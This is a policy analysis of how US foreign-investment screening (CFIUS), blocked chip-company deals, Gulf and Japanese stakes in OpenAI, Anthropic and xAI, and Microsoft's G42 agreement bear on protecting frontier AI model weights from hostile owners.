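Parties that fail to make a compulsory filing can be penalized. In 2025 CFIUS issued two formal findings that parties had broken the compulsory filing rule. It was also investigating other possible failures to file, some of which the parties had reported themselves. Covington put the maximum penalty in 2023 at $250,000 or the value of the transaction.

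The voluntary disclosures suggest that the rule deters some investors from skipping a required filing. A pension fund or a large manufacturer that expects to bring more deals to CFIUS has good reason to protect its record, and its lawyers will check whether it must file. Two findings in a year are weak evidence of how many investors ignore the rule, because CFIUS has to discover a deal before it can find a violation.

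A penalty based on a deal's value is less effective against an investor who wants access to a developer's technology. If the investor paid $5 million for a small stake and an observer's seat, a fine equal to the price would cost another $5 million, a small fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model. An intelligence service could easily afford that fine, and the investment vehicle it used might have no other assets for the government to seize.

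Freshfields concludes that trying to avoid CFIUS's notice on a risky deal is unlikely to be worthwhile. This is good advice for a buyer who wants a business, since Suirui lost control of Jupiter and may lose the money it paid. It is less convincing for a buyer who wants only a copy of the weights.

The threat of a penalty probably affects the American company more than an offshore vehicle investing in it, because the company also risks a fine and cannot disappear as easily. The threat gives the company's lawyers a reason to find out who an investor is before the money arrives.

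## Blocked semiconductor deals as precedents

In the United States, only the President can prohibit a deal outright. Presidents had used that power eleven times by January 2026, according to Linklaters' *Lessons from recent decisions by US foreign investment authorities*. Four of the targets were chip companies or chip businesses, and none was a frontier AI developer. In two other chip cases, CFIUS's objections ended one sale without a presidential order, and the British government reversed another purchase. These six deals are the best public record of how governments screen purchases of advanced technology.

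CFIUS does not treat its past cases as binding. According to the Treasury Department's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests*, issued after the most recent chip order, each outcome reflects only the facts of that deal, not a general position on a country or industry. Linklaters nevertheless sees a longstanding pattern of objections to Chinese purchases of chip companies.

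| Buyer and target | Decision | Legal instrument | Stated reason | Had the deal closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Chip (China), Aixtron (Germany) | 2 December 2016 | Presidential order under Section 721, for the US business only | Military uses of Aixtron's technical knowledge and experience | No |
| Canyon Bridge (US firm with a Chinese state-owned parent), Lattice (US) | 13 September 2017 | Presidential order under Section 721 | Transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role, supply chain security, US government use of Lattice chips | No |
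| Broadcom (Singapore), Qualcomm (US) | 12 March 2018 | Presidential order under Section 721, after a CFIUS interim order | Cuts in research that would help Chinese rivals | No |
| Wise Road (China), Magnachip (South Korea, incorporated in Delaware) | December 2021 | None; the parties gave up after CFIUS objected | Security risks that CFIUS did not describe in public | No |
| Nexperia (Dutch, with a Chinese parent), Newport Wafer Fab (UK) | 16 November 2022 | Final order under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Loss of British chip capability and access to local know-how | Yes, 16 months earlier |
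| HieFo (Delaware, under a Chinese citizen's control), Emcore's chip business (US) | 2 January 2026 | Presidential order under Section 721 | Access to intellectual property and expertise; diversion of chip supply | Yes, 20 months earlier |

### State money behind the buyer

Aixtron makes machines that deposit the thin layers in compound semiconductors, which are used in lasers, LEDs and radar. Fujian Grand Chip, a Chinese investment fund, offered about €670 million for the company, according to the National Law Review. Treasury's objection was unusually broad. Covington's *President Obama Blocks Chinese Acquisition of Aixtron SE* (2016) quotes Treasury as saying that the risk related to the military applications of Aixtron's "overall technical body of knowledge and experience". The same reasoning would cover an AI developer's training methods and the experience of its research staff as well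 as its model weights.

Treasury said that some of Grand Chip's investors had Chinese government ownership, according to BloombergQuint's *Obama Impedes Chinese Takeover of Aixtron on Security Risk* (2016). *US moves to block Chinese purchase of German tech firm Aixtron* (2016) reports that CFIUS and President Obama concluded that no conditions could resolve the security risk.

Because Aixtron was German, the President could prohibit only the purchase of its American business. AIXTRON (2016) told investors that this business consisted of its American subsidiary and any company asset used in the subsidiary's US activities, including US patents. The order did not stop Grand Chip from buying Aixtron's shares, though the offer lapsed soon afterwards. If a French AI developer served American customers through a subsidiary in New York, its model weights would arguably be an asset used in the American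 business, so an order could cover them. But the parent would have a copy in Paris, and a buyer that acquired only the parent would get it. The order would therefore protect the weights only if it caused the whole deal to collapse.

The Lattice case was harder to judge from the buyer's name. Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm headquartered in the United States, offered $1.3 billion for Lattice. The firm was reportedly funded by the Chinese government (Jalinous, Mildorf and Schomig, *CFIUS*, 2017). Greenberg Traurig (2017) traces ownership of the American purchasing company to China Venture Capital Fund Corporation, which belongs to Chinese state-owned entities. The title of the President's order (Federal Register, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of Lattice Semiconductor Corporation*, 2017) names the Chinese fund as the buyer and omits Canyon Bridge.

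The Lattice case shows that a buyer backed by a foreign state can be blocked even if its headquarters are in the United States. It is weaker evidence that CFIUS can find deliberately hidden state backing, because the parties had filed the deal, the chain of ownership was indirect but traceable, and officials had almost a year to study it. An intelligence service's investment in an AI laboratory through a friendly businessman would be much harder to trace.

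Lattice Semiconductor (2017) said that CFIUS sent the case to the President after failing to agree on mitigation measures with the parties. The company still maintained that the sale was in the best interests of its employees and the United States. The President's order blocking the sale (White House, 2017) also prohibited any other transaction intended to evade it, so the same investors could not lawfully try again through a new company.

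### A buyer who might spend too little

Broadcom, then a Singapore company, made an unsolicited bid of about $117 billion for Qualcomm, the American designer of mobile phone chips. Qualcomm's directors refused, so Broadcom asked the shareholders to elect its own candidates to the board. On 5 March 2018 Treasury explained CFIUS's concerns in a letter to the two companies' lawyers. CFIUS was less concerned about spying than about Qualcomm's research. It feared that Broadcom would run Qualcomm for short-term profit and cut the research that had made it a leader in 5G, the new mobile network standard. Chinese companies, above all Huawei, could then gain more influence over the standard. President Trump prohibited the takeover a week after the letter.

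Broadcom's blocked bid for Qualcomm is the closest precedent for objecting to a careless owner of an AI developer. A foreign company that planned to buy a leading American laboratory and halve its research budget could meet the same objection, even if it came from a friendly country. Applying the argument to security spending would extend it, because Treasury feared that Qualcomm would fall behind, not that its technology would leak. But an owner who let a rival steal the weights would also reduce the United States' lead, and the law allows CFIUS to consider that loss.

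Officials would still need evidence of how the buyer was likely to behave. In Broadcom's case, they could point to the company's statements and to the $106 billion of debt it had arranged for the bid, which would have pressured it to cut costs. Few buyers announce that they plan to spend less on cybersecurity, so CFIUS would have to infer such a plan from the buyer's record at other companies, its debts, or its refusal to promise a minimum budget.

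CFIUS also had to act quickly because Broadcom was moving its legal home to the United States. Broadcom completed the move in April 2018, weeks after the order. If it had done so before the order, CFIUS might have had no foreign buyer to review.

### Small deals and closed deals

Magnachip had nearly all its staff and factories in South Korea, but it was a Delaware company with shares listed in New York. CFIUS asked for a filing after Wise Road, a Beijing investment firm, agreed to buy it for about $1.4 billion in 2021. The parties abandoned the sale that December. CFIUS might likewise claim authority over the sale of an AI laboratory that is incorporated in Delaware but has its researchers in Seoul or Paris.

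Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, already owned 14 percent of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in South Wales, when it bought the rest in July 2021. The British government ordered it to sell that 86 percent in November 2022, under a law that had come into force after the purchase. The government was concerned about the chips Nexperia might develop at the site and the access it might gain to neighbouring companies' expertise. An AI laboratory can give its owner similar access, because researchers at rival laboratories often know each other and change jobs frequently.

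The Emcore sale was much smaller. HieFo paid $2.92 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Blocks HieFo Chip Deal With Emcore, Citing Security* (2026), for a business that made chips from indium phosphide, a material used in lasers for fibre-optic links. The deal was a management buyout, and HieFo's founder, Genzao Zhang, had been Emcore's vice president of engineering (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Emcore stated in the sale contract that the business produced no critical technologies, so the parties did not have to file before closing, as Linklaters explains. CFIUS could still review the deal because HieFo had acquired control.

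An AI developer could truthfully make the same statement about its weights when no export control applies to them. The sale price would also be an unreliable guide to the danger, because a failing laboratory might sell for a few million dollars and still hold a capable model and years of notes on how to train one.

CFIUS told Emcore and HieFo that it saw a risk of access to Emcore's "intellectual property, proprietary know-how, and expertise", in the words of the Treasury Department. Emcore's *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines* attributes the failure to HieFo's inability to resolve the concerns about its own ownership and control. Emcore has had a new owner since 2025 and has good reason to distance itself from the sale, but its account is consistent with the order.

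President Trump signed the HieFo order on 2 January 2026, but it almost certainly appears in the committee's figures for 2025. CFIUS counts presidential decisions by the year in which it began the review, and it reports two for 2025 without naming the deals. One must be Jupiter Systems, whose review began in April 2025. Judging by the overall total, the other is probably HieFo. Jalinous and colleagues counted Lattice as the fourth deal that a president had blocked, and CFIUS lists seven decisions for the years after 2017. That makes eleven, which is also Linklaters' count including HieFo. If the 2025 figure left out HieFo, HieFo would be the twelfth.

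### What a forced sale gives back

The forced sale seems to have worked for Emcore's chip business. Semtech (2026), an American chip company, announced on 3 March that it had bought HieFo for about $34 million, with no objection from CFIUS. It acquired a working site in Alhambra, California, and the people who ran it, and said it would expand the site and hire more staff. Another American company, Vishay, bought Newport Wafer Fab for $177 million in 2024.

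A chip factory can change hands in this way because most of its value is in equipment, relationships with suppliers, and skills that workers learn by practice. Even if Nexperia had kept a copy of every process document from Newport, it would have needed a similar factory and people who could run it to make the same chips.

Chip companies, too, can permanently lose control of some technology. Zhang knew Emcore's technology before HieFo existed, and no order could remove that knowledge. The White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* deals with copies much as the Jupiter Systems order did, through a certificate, audits and inspections in the United States. CFIUS could also interview employees, and had 90 days after the certificate to complete its checks.

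These checks help find documents left on a company server, but they can't prove that no other copy exists. The problem is much worse for model weights, because the owner can run a copy on rented chips without the developer's staff, and a two-terabyte file fits on a pocket-sized drive.

A hostile owner could therefore copy the weights on the first day, cooperate fully with the order twenty months later, and sell the developer to an American company. It would recover some or all of its money and keep the copy. A forced seller does not always lose money. HieFo sold for more than eleven times what it had paid for the Emcore assets, although it had developed the business in the meantime and Semtech bought the whole company.

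The HieFo order would also need different wording for an AI developer. Until the sale, it barred HieFo from giving outsiders access to the Emcore assets or to technical information about them, but let HieFo's own personnel keep working. This makes sense for a factory that would have to close without its staff. At an AI developer, the main danger would be the new owner's own people, so a better template is the Jupiter Systems order, which immediately barred the parent company's staff from the source code.

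### Keeping the buyer out until the decision

Nobody can recall copied model weights, so officials have to control access to them while a case is still open. In two of the chip cases, CFIUS used interim orders to stop a change of ownership. On 4 March 2018, two days before Qualcomm's shareholders were due to vote on Broadcom's candidates, it ordered Qualcomm to postpone the meeting for 30 days. In June 2021 it ordered Magnachip and Wise Road not to complete their deal during the review. These orders worked because the buyers needed votes or shares to get what they wanted.

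An order that only froze the shares of an AI developer would leave the buyer other ways to reach the weights, such as a joint project that had already begun. An interim order would therefore have to cover access directly. At a minimum, it should:

- prohibit the buyer's staff and contractors from copying the weights or logging in to any system that holds them;
- stop the developer from moving the weights to new sites, including data centres that the buyer owns or rents;
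- require the developer to preserve its access records, so that officials can later check whether a copy left;
- if the deal has closed, give control of access to someone whom the government has approved and the owner cannot dismiss.

CFIUS may act too slowly because it has to finish its risk analysis before it imposes conditions. If it has never examined the developer, the analysis could take weeks, while a buyer with access needs only a few hours to copy the weights. CFIUS could shorten the delay by drafting a standard order for AI developers in advance and adding the company's details later. Even a prompt order would be too late if the buyer had closed the deal a month before the government heard of it.

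Reviewing a deal before it closes gives better protection than reviewing it afterward. The proposed buyers of Lattice, Aixtron and Magnachip never took ownership, so officials did not have to search for copies a new owner had made. An AI developer can get some of the same protection by contract, whether or not the law requires a filing. The parties can agree that the sale will close only after CFIUS clears it, and that the buyer will have no access to the weights, architecture or training code until then.

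A buyer would reasonably want to examine a model before paying billions of dollars for it, and can learn most of what it needs by using the model through an interface, with a limit on the number of queries to prevent distillation. An independent expert could check the developer's claims about training costs and data, and report the conclusions without the technical details. These arrangements are inconvenient, and a seller short of money may drop them to close the deal quickly.

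A contract also does not protect against a seller who cooperates with the buyer or a founder who doesn't care. To cover those cases, the law would have to require a filing before any foreign buyer takes control of a frontier developer, and prohibit access until the deal is cleared. The current rules do not, since a private company from a friendly country might buy a whole developer without filing.

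The delay hurts honest buyers. If a review took almost a year, as Lattice's did, the model that attracted the buyer might be out of date when the deal closed. The buyer would still get the staff, the customers and the next model, which are probably worth more to a long-term owner. A buyer who insisted on having the current weights immediately would give officials some reason to ask why.

### How quickly a copy loses value

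Models become outdated, which is also the best argument against worrying too much about copies. If a stolen model is ten months ahead of the best publicly downloadable one, a competitor gains at most ten months of commercial advantage. On this view, stealing weights is more like stealing next season's designs than stealing a factory, and strict limits on every foreign deal would do more harm than good.

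The commercial loss does have a limit, but that does not make a late order more useful, because an owner who copies the weights benefits most before the order arrives. The Newport order came sixteen months after closing, and the HieFo order came twenty months after. If the weights gave a ten-month lead, an owner who copied them at closing would have used up that lead before either order.

The length of the lead also depends on whether other developers keep publishing strong models. If they stopped or fell further behind, old weights would stay valuable for longer. A thief can also build a better model by training the stolen one further or using its answers as training data, so part of the advantage may carry over to that model.

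The risk of misuse changes on a different schedule. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as defenders repair them, perhaps with the help of newer models. But hospitals and power companies often run old software for years, and attackers could still exploit it with an old model. Information that helps someone make a biological weapon does not go out of date.

An owner can also take more than one model. If a hostile company buys Tarn when its current model is new, and Tarn finishes another every six months, the owner could have copied four models by the twentieth month, the original and three successors. A forced sale at that point would not recover any of them, but it would keep the owner from getting the fifth, which would be worth far more than the first. An interim order in the second month would have protected the three successors as well.

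## Foreign state money in American AI developers

Most of the buyers in the chip cases wanted a whole company, but foreign states have bought minority stakes in American AI developers through funding rounds. Funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore have backed one or more of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. SoftBank, a listed Japanese company, is among OpenAI's largest shareholders. No CFIUS filing for any of these stakes is publicly known, but the law keeps filings confidential, so CFIUS may have cleared some of them or may never have seen them.

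### The investors and their stakes

MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, has stakes in all three developers. An Abu Dhabi government council on AI established it in March 2024, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's board meeting* (2025) from WAM, the Emirati state news agency. Its founding partners were Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an AI company. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). He also chairs G42, whose chief executive attended the MGX board meeting that WAM describes. G42 develops its own AI models, so some of the people who oversee Abu Dhabi's stakes in American developers also run a company that could use what those developers know.

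Announcements of funding rounds usually give the total and the main participants, but not each investor's share. The main sources for the rounds below are *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) for MGX; *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* (Darasha) for Qatar's fund; and *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* (KSL) for Singapore's. Humain and SoftBank announced their own figures.

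| Investor | Developer | Known investments |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Co-led a $30 billion round, joined a $65 billion round, and reportedly bought more in the November 2026 public offering |
| MGX | OpenAI | Co-led a $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment |
| MGX | xAI | Joined a $20 billion round |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Anthropic | Joined rounds of $13 billion, $30 billion and $65 billion |
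| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | $3 billion |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Led the $30 billion round with others and co-led the $65 billion round |
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI | About $64.6 billion committed in total, for a stake of about 13 percent |

QIA has also invested in xAI, according to Semafor. Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, held a stake in xAI. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so Humain now holds a small part of a much larger company.

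MGX has not published its percentage of Anthropic, but its reported gain allows a rough estimate. An MGX spokesperson said the stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion after the first day of trading, Varghese reports. Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the offering, according to *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*, the Peruvian newspaper Gestión's version of a Bloomberg report. The gain equals about 1.4 percent of that valuation. Even if MGX had paid $20 billion for its shares, its stake would be under 3 percent.

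Some of the money MGX invests may not be Emirati. NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* reports that MGX closed a $49 billion fund in 2026 with investors from Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America. If the fund holds shares in an AI developer, CFIUS would have to look at the fund's investors as well as Abu Dhabi to learn who was behind the stake.

### Who controls the votes

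None of these investors could outvote the people who run the developers. Anthropic's seven founders hold a single special share through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Holders of ordinary Class A shares split the other 49.9 percent, so an investor with 2 percent of the Class A shares has about 1 percent of the votes. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the directors.

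Anthropic also issues non-voting Class N shares, mainly to strategic business partners, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Google and Amazon hold some. The public offering sold Class A shares, so MGX has at least some votes if it bought in the offering. Non-voting shares generally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. A foreign fund that bought Google's Class N shares would therefore get votes that Google did not have.

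A non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the OpenAI company in which outsiders invest. The board that OpenAI announced when it reorganised in October 2025 included nobody from SoftBank or MGX. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and therefore xAI. Among Anthropic's main backers, KSL mentions board representation only for Spark Capital, an American venture firm.

These arrangements protect the developers from a foreign takeover better than CFIUS could, since they apply every day and to every shareholder. But they don't require the people in control to keep the weights safe, or limit what a founder may agree to in a contract with an investor.

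### How a stake stays outside review

To keep a foreign state's stake in an AI developer outside CFIUS review, a lawyer would give the investor few or no votes and no vetoes, so that it had no control. The contract would also leave out the three rights that make a non-controlling stake reviewable: a board or observer seat, a say in decisions about the developer's technology, and access to non-public technical information.

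The model contracts of America's National Venture Capital Association include standard terms that deny these rights to foreign investors. A developer can use the same terms in every round instead of negotiating them with each fund.

The contract has to deal with requests that look routine, such as the letter many investment funds ask for that lets them consult management and inspect the company's books or premises. A visit to a laboratory could reveal technical information, so the letter would have to limit the investor to financial reports, which CFIUS's rules allow. An AI developer's financial reports are unusually informative, since a jump in spending on computing power may indicate the size of the next training run. That would interest a rival but would be of little help in stealing model weights.

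A state fund with 2 percent is also far below the 25 percent stake at which a state-owned buyer must file. Like the fund that wanted 5 percent of Tarn with no extra rights, it does not have to file on these terms. Without filing, it does not get the safe harbour that comes with clearance, but the fund has little need for that protection while it stays passive.

SoftBank's stake in OpenAI is too large for the passive-investor exception, but CFIUS could review it only if it gave SoftBank control or one of the three rights. A board seat would probably be enough, because OpenAI holds personal data on so many users.

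A public listing makes passive ownership easier because anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares, and the developer cannot choose its shareholders as it can in a private round. Gestión reports that before Anthropic's offering, several banks refused orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, or thought those institutions unlikely to receive shares, partly because of American arms export rules. To get around this, the family office of a Chinese technology founder placed an order through a trust in the British Virgin Islands, and other investors considered special purpose vehicles or swaps, which are contracts that pay the return on a share without ownership of it.

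Banks had imposed a similar ban in SpaceX's offering, but investors from mainland China and Hong Kong could buy the shares once trading began. The exclusion therefore kept them only from the first allocation. It probably did little to protect the weights, because a small shareholder in a listed company learns roughly what every other shareholder learns.

### Cerebras and G42

CFIUS has been more visible in deals involving AI hardware companies. Cerebras, a Californian company that builds very large chips for training and running AI models, filed to go public in September 2024. It disclosed in its prospectus that G42 was both an investor and its main customer, providing 87 percent of its revenue in the first half of that year. G42 had agreed to buy another $335 million of shares.

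The two companies had notified CFIUS of the share purchase. They then changed the terms so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares. Cerebras told investors that it believed CFIUS had no jurisdiction over a sale of non-voting shares, and that the companies had asked to withdraw the notice.

Even after the change, the review held up the public offering, and Cerebras did not announce until March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the sale. Cerebras withdrew the offering that October, after raising $1.1 billion privately. Neither company published the committee's reasoning or any conditions.

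American officials had worried for some time that G42's links to Chinese companies could give China access to American technology. Non-voting shares do not address that worry if the investor is also buying the chips. G42 also had influence as a customer, because a company that gets seven-eighths of its revenue from one buyer will find it hard to refuse that buyer's requests. CFIUS may have seen this influence as a reason to keep reviewing the deal, though it has not said so.

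The case suggests that changing the share class does not guarantee a quick end to a CFIUS review. It is weaker evidence about AI developers. Commerce has controlled exports of many advanced chips for years, so a chip company is much more likely to have a critical technology than a developer whose main secret is its weights. Also, no Gulf investor is known to supply close to 87 percent of a frontier developer's revenue.

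### Rain AI

In 2022 Prosperity7, the venture capital arm of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round for Rain AI, a San Francisco start-up designing chips that imitate features of the brain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had invested in Rain personally, and OpenAI had signed a non-binding agreement in 2019 to spend $51 million on Rain's chips.

Press reports in November 2023 revealed that CFIUS, after a review, had required Prosperity7 to sell its shares, which went to an American venture firm called Grep VC. There was no presidential order, and CFIUS gave no public explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the problem was a right in the contract, the chip designs, or concern about where the Saudi fund might send them.

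The amount was far smaller than the Gulf's later investments, which confirms that CFIUS does not ignore a stake because it is inexpensive. The reported sale came more than a year after the funding round. That delay matters less for an unfinished chip design than it would for model weights.

A little over two years later, Humain invested $3 billion in xAI, and the US government did not publicly object. The Saudi state backed both investors. The Trump administration had meanwhile promised faster reviews for investors from partner countries, but the terms of the two deals may explain the different outcomes as much as a change of policy does. Public information doesn't show whether CFIUS examined Humain's stake.

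### What Anthropic's chief executive told his staff

When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A company owned by Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, bought about $500 million of the shares.

In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in an internal message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes it. Amodei accepted that the money would "enrich dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it", but he called the idea that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

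He argued that Anthropic could not easily stay at the frontier without this capital. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*, a Particle.news summary, reports that he estimated that more than $100 billion was available in the Middle East, and that he planned narrow, purely financial deals to limit investors' leverage. In the passages WIRED published, he still opposed large training clusters in the region because he thought authoritarian governments should not control the AI supply chain.

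Amodei recognized the main weakness in his plan, writing that the prospect of money in later rounds could give investors some soft power and make it harder to resist their other requests. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to those requests, and holding firm if investors pressed them.

### Whether passive money buys influence

Defenders of these investments can argue that a fund with no board seat, no access to technical information and 1 percent of the votes cannot order anyone to copy model weights. Its money pays for computing power, and a developer that refuses it may fall behind a competitor that accepts. According to Varghese, MGX said that Anthropic's $65 billion round would also support safety research, though a shareholder can be expected to describe the company's plans favourably.

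MGX also has a financial reason to protect Anthropic's weights, since its stake would probably lose value if thieves published them. A state that wanted a copy would have to weigh the benefit against the risk of losing a $20 billion gain and its access to American chips. This argument is fairly strong for Abu Dhabi, which has made AI central to its economic plans, but it would be weaker for a state that held a small stake and expected to lose American goodwill anyway.

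Critics doubt that the terms describe the whole relationship. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, points out that Anthropic published a policy paper in May 2026 warning against authoritarian control of AI while Abu Dhabi, which he calls a repressive monarchy, owned part of the company. He mainly accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy, and does not show that Abu Dhabi has influenced its security or obtained technical information.

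Anthropic's rules for its own customers make the criticism harder to dismiss. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies more than half owned by entities from China and other countries it considers adversarial. It argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or help intelligence agencies, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. MGX and QIA would also have to obey their governments. Anthropic can reply that the UAE and Qatar are American partners, and that a passive shareholder has much less to hand over than a customer who can query the model repeatedly and use the answers to train another.

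SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI is clearer evidence that an investor can influence a developer without votes. SoftBank, which had no seat on OpenAI's board, agreed to provide $30 billion of a $40 billion round, but only $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise its corporate structure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the reorganisation in October, though it had its own reasons to do so and could have refused and accepted $10 billion less.

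Lawyers and officials could examine that condition because it was written down. An understanding that a fund will join the next round if the developer is helpful would leave no such record. CFIUS would also find it hard to treat as control, because a chief executive who makes a concession in the hope of further investment has still made the decision himself.

A foreign state fund's influence over a developer depends on how much the developer needs its money. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the blogger thezvi's post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A company with that much cash can risk displeasing a fund that contributed a few billion. But the same post puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it may need large investors again. A stock market listing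 also makes a developer less dependent on any one fund, because it can sell shares to the public.

A developer would be most vulnerable if a funding round failed when a large bill for computing power was due. An investor could then ask for an observer seat or a joint research project in return for saving the company. The seat would be a new right that might give CFIUS jurisdiction, and the project would be a new contract. The managers would have a strong incentive to agree before consulting their lawyers.

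### When the investor's state also hosts the data centre

A shareholder doesn't normally hold a developer's model weights, but the operator of a data centre might. G42 is developing Stargate UAE, a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI. SoftBank is also a partner. Under the plan announced in May 2025, G42 builds the site, and OpenAI and Oracle, the American cloud company, operate it. Humain and xAI have also announced plans for a large data centre in Saudi Arabia.

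If OpenAI serves its best models from the Abu Dhabi site, it will have to load their weights onto machines there. American staff may run the machines, but G42 would still know the building, its power supply and its local workers, and the Emirati government could order G42 to let officials in. MGX's 1 or 2 percent of the votes in an American developer seems a minor risk by comparison.

Hosting raises a smaller concern inside the United States. MGX and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, according to Varghese. A data centre's owner often provides only the building, electricity and cooling, while the tenant owns the servers and controls their software. A developer that rents space on those terms keeps much more control over its weights than one that also rents the machines. CFIUS could review the foreign purchase of an American data centre operator, but an American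 developer's decision to use a site in Abu Dhabi is not a foreign investment in a US business.

The equity stake and the hosting contract can be part of the same relationship. If the stake gave Abu Dhabi a board seat, CFIUS could review it, ask for related agreements, and impose conditions on where the developer stored its weights. When lawyers make the stake passive, they also remove the committee's reason to look at the hosting contract.

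Export licences for chips are then the government's best opportunity to set terms. Advanced American chips need a licence to go to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised large shipments to G42 and Humain. The department can require security measures at a site before the chips arrive, such as limits on who may enter and which companies may use the machines. A licence would need to cover model weights explicitly to protect them, because a rule that only stops chips from reaching China could fail to restrict where copied weights are sent.

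## Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42: security conditions without a screening decision

Chip licences had already given the US government influence over one deal that CFIUS could not review. On 15 April 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced a $1.5 billion investment for a minority stake in G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other important systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the two companies planned to sell AI services together across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa.

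Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which sets security rules for their joint work. Despite the name, no government is a party to it. The companies wrote it in consultation with American and Emirati officials, and each gives assurances to its own government.

### Why CFIUS had no case

CFIUS reviews foreign investment in US businesses, so its review did not cover Microsoft's investment in G42, an Emirati company. The US outbound investment rule, which targets China, would not have covered the deal either. In 2024, CFIUS dealt with G42 only as a buyer of shares in Cerebras.

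The deal also reversed the usual risk, because the investor already had the sensitive technology. American officials worried that Microsoft's chips and model weights would reach G42 and then China.

Microsoft could buy the shares without permission, but its plans for the Emirates depended on advanced chips that it could not export without Commerce Department licences. No American rule restricted the export of AI models at the time, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), which carries an interview Smith gave Reuters that May. Officials could therefore bargain over weights only because Microsoft also wanted to ship chips. They would have had much less influence over a developer that sent its weights to a foreign data centre that already had enough chips.

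Smith called the provisions for government approval "informal". He said that with Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, "one knows pretty clearly whether she approves or rejects something". Unlike CFIUS, officials did not have to meet a deadline or complete a risk analysis before Microsoft bought its stake.

### What outsiders know of the terms

The text of the agreement is not public. Microsoft (2025) lists its subjects as cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers. The companies gave more detail to Reuters and to a group of American researchers who visited the Emirates in late 2024. Their study, *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The UAE embassy helped arrange some of the researchers' meetings.

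Press reports describe additional terms that the companies may not have confirmed. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) relays a Financial Times report on the removal of Huawei equipment. CSIS cites Semafor on terms covering uses, encryption and audits. GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE* describes limits on access in the first chip licence.

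| Subject | What Microsoft or G42 said | What the press reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese suppliers | G42 scrapped Chinese hardware, including Huawei's, and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies | G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment in a deal that required negotiation with the Biden administration |
| Customers | G42 must check who its customers are, and may not let Chinese companies train models with Microsoft's technology | The first chip licence bars Chinese officials and people under sanctions from Microsoft's site |
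| Uses | Both companies must meet standards for responsible AI | G42 may not use Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and needs Microsoft's permission to share them with other governments or armed forces |
| Security of the site | Staff vetting, access controls and more than 100 measures from a US government catalogue | Military-grade encryption, and audits by US Defense Department contractors |
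| Breach | Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London | No further detail |

The companies announced the agreement before they had settled how to protect model weights. Smith told Reuters a month later that a second phase could include exporting weights, but that this was still to be worked out. Developers could not encrypt weights while a model was running, and he thought a technical solution was at least a year away. One option was a "vault within a vault", in which Microsoft would put the chips and weights in a physically separate part of a data centre and restrict entry. Physical separation would not by itself prevent remote access.

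Outsiders also don't know how large the penalties are, what counts as a breach, what the auditors found, or which models' weights are in the UAE. The weights of some closed models are probably there, since Microsoft said in November 2025 that it uses its chips in the country to provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

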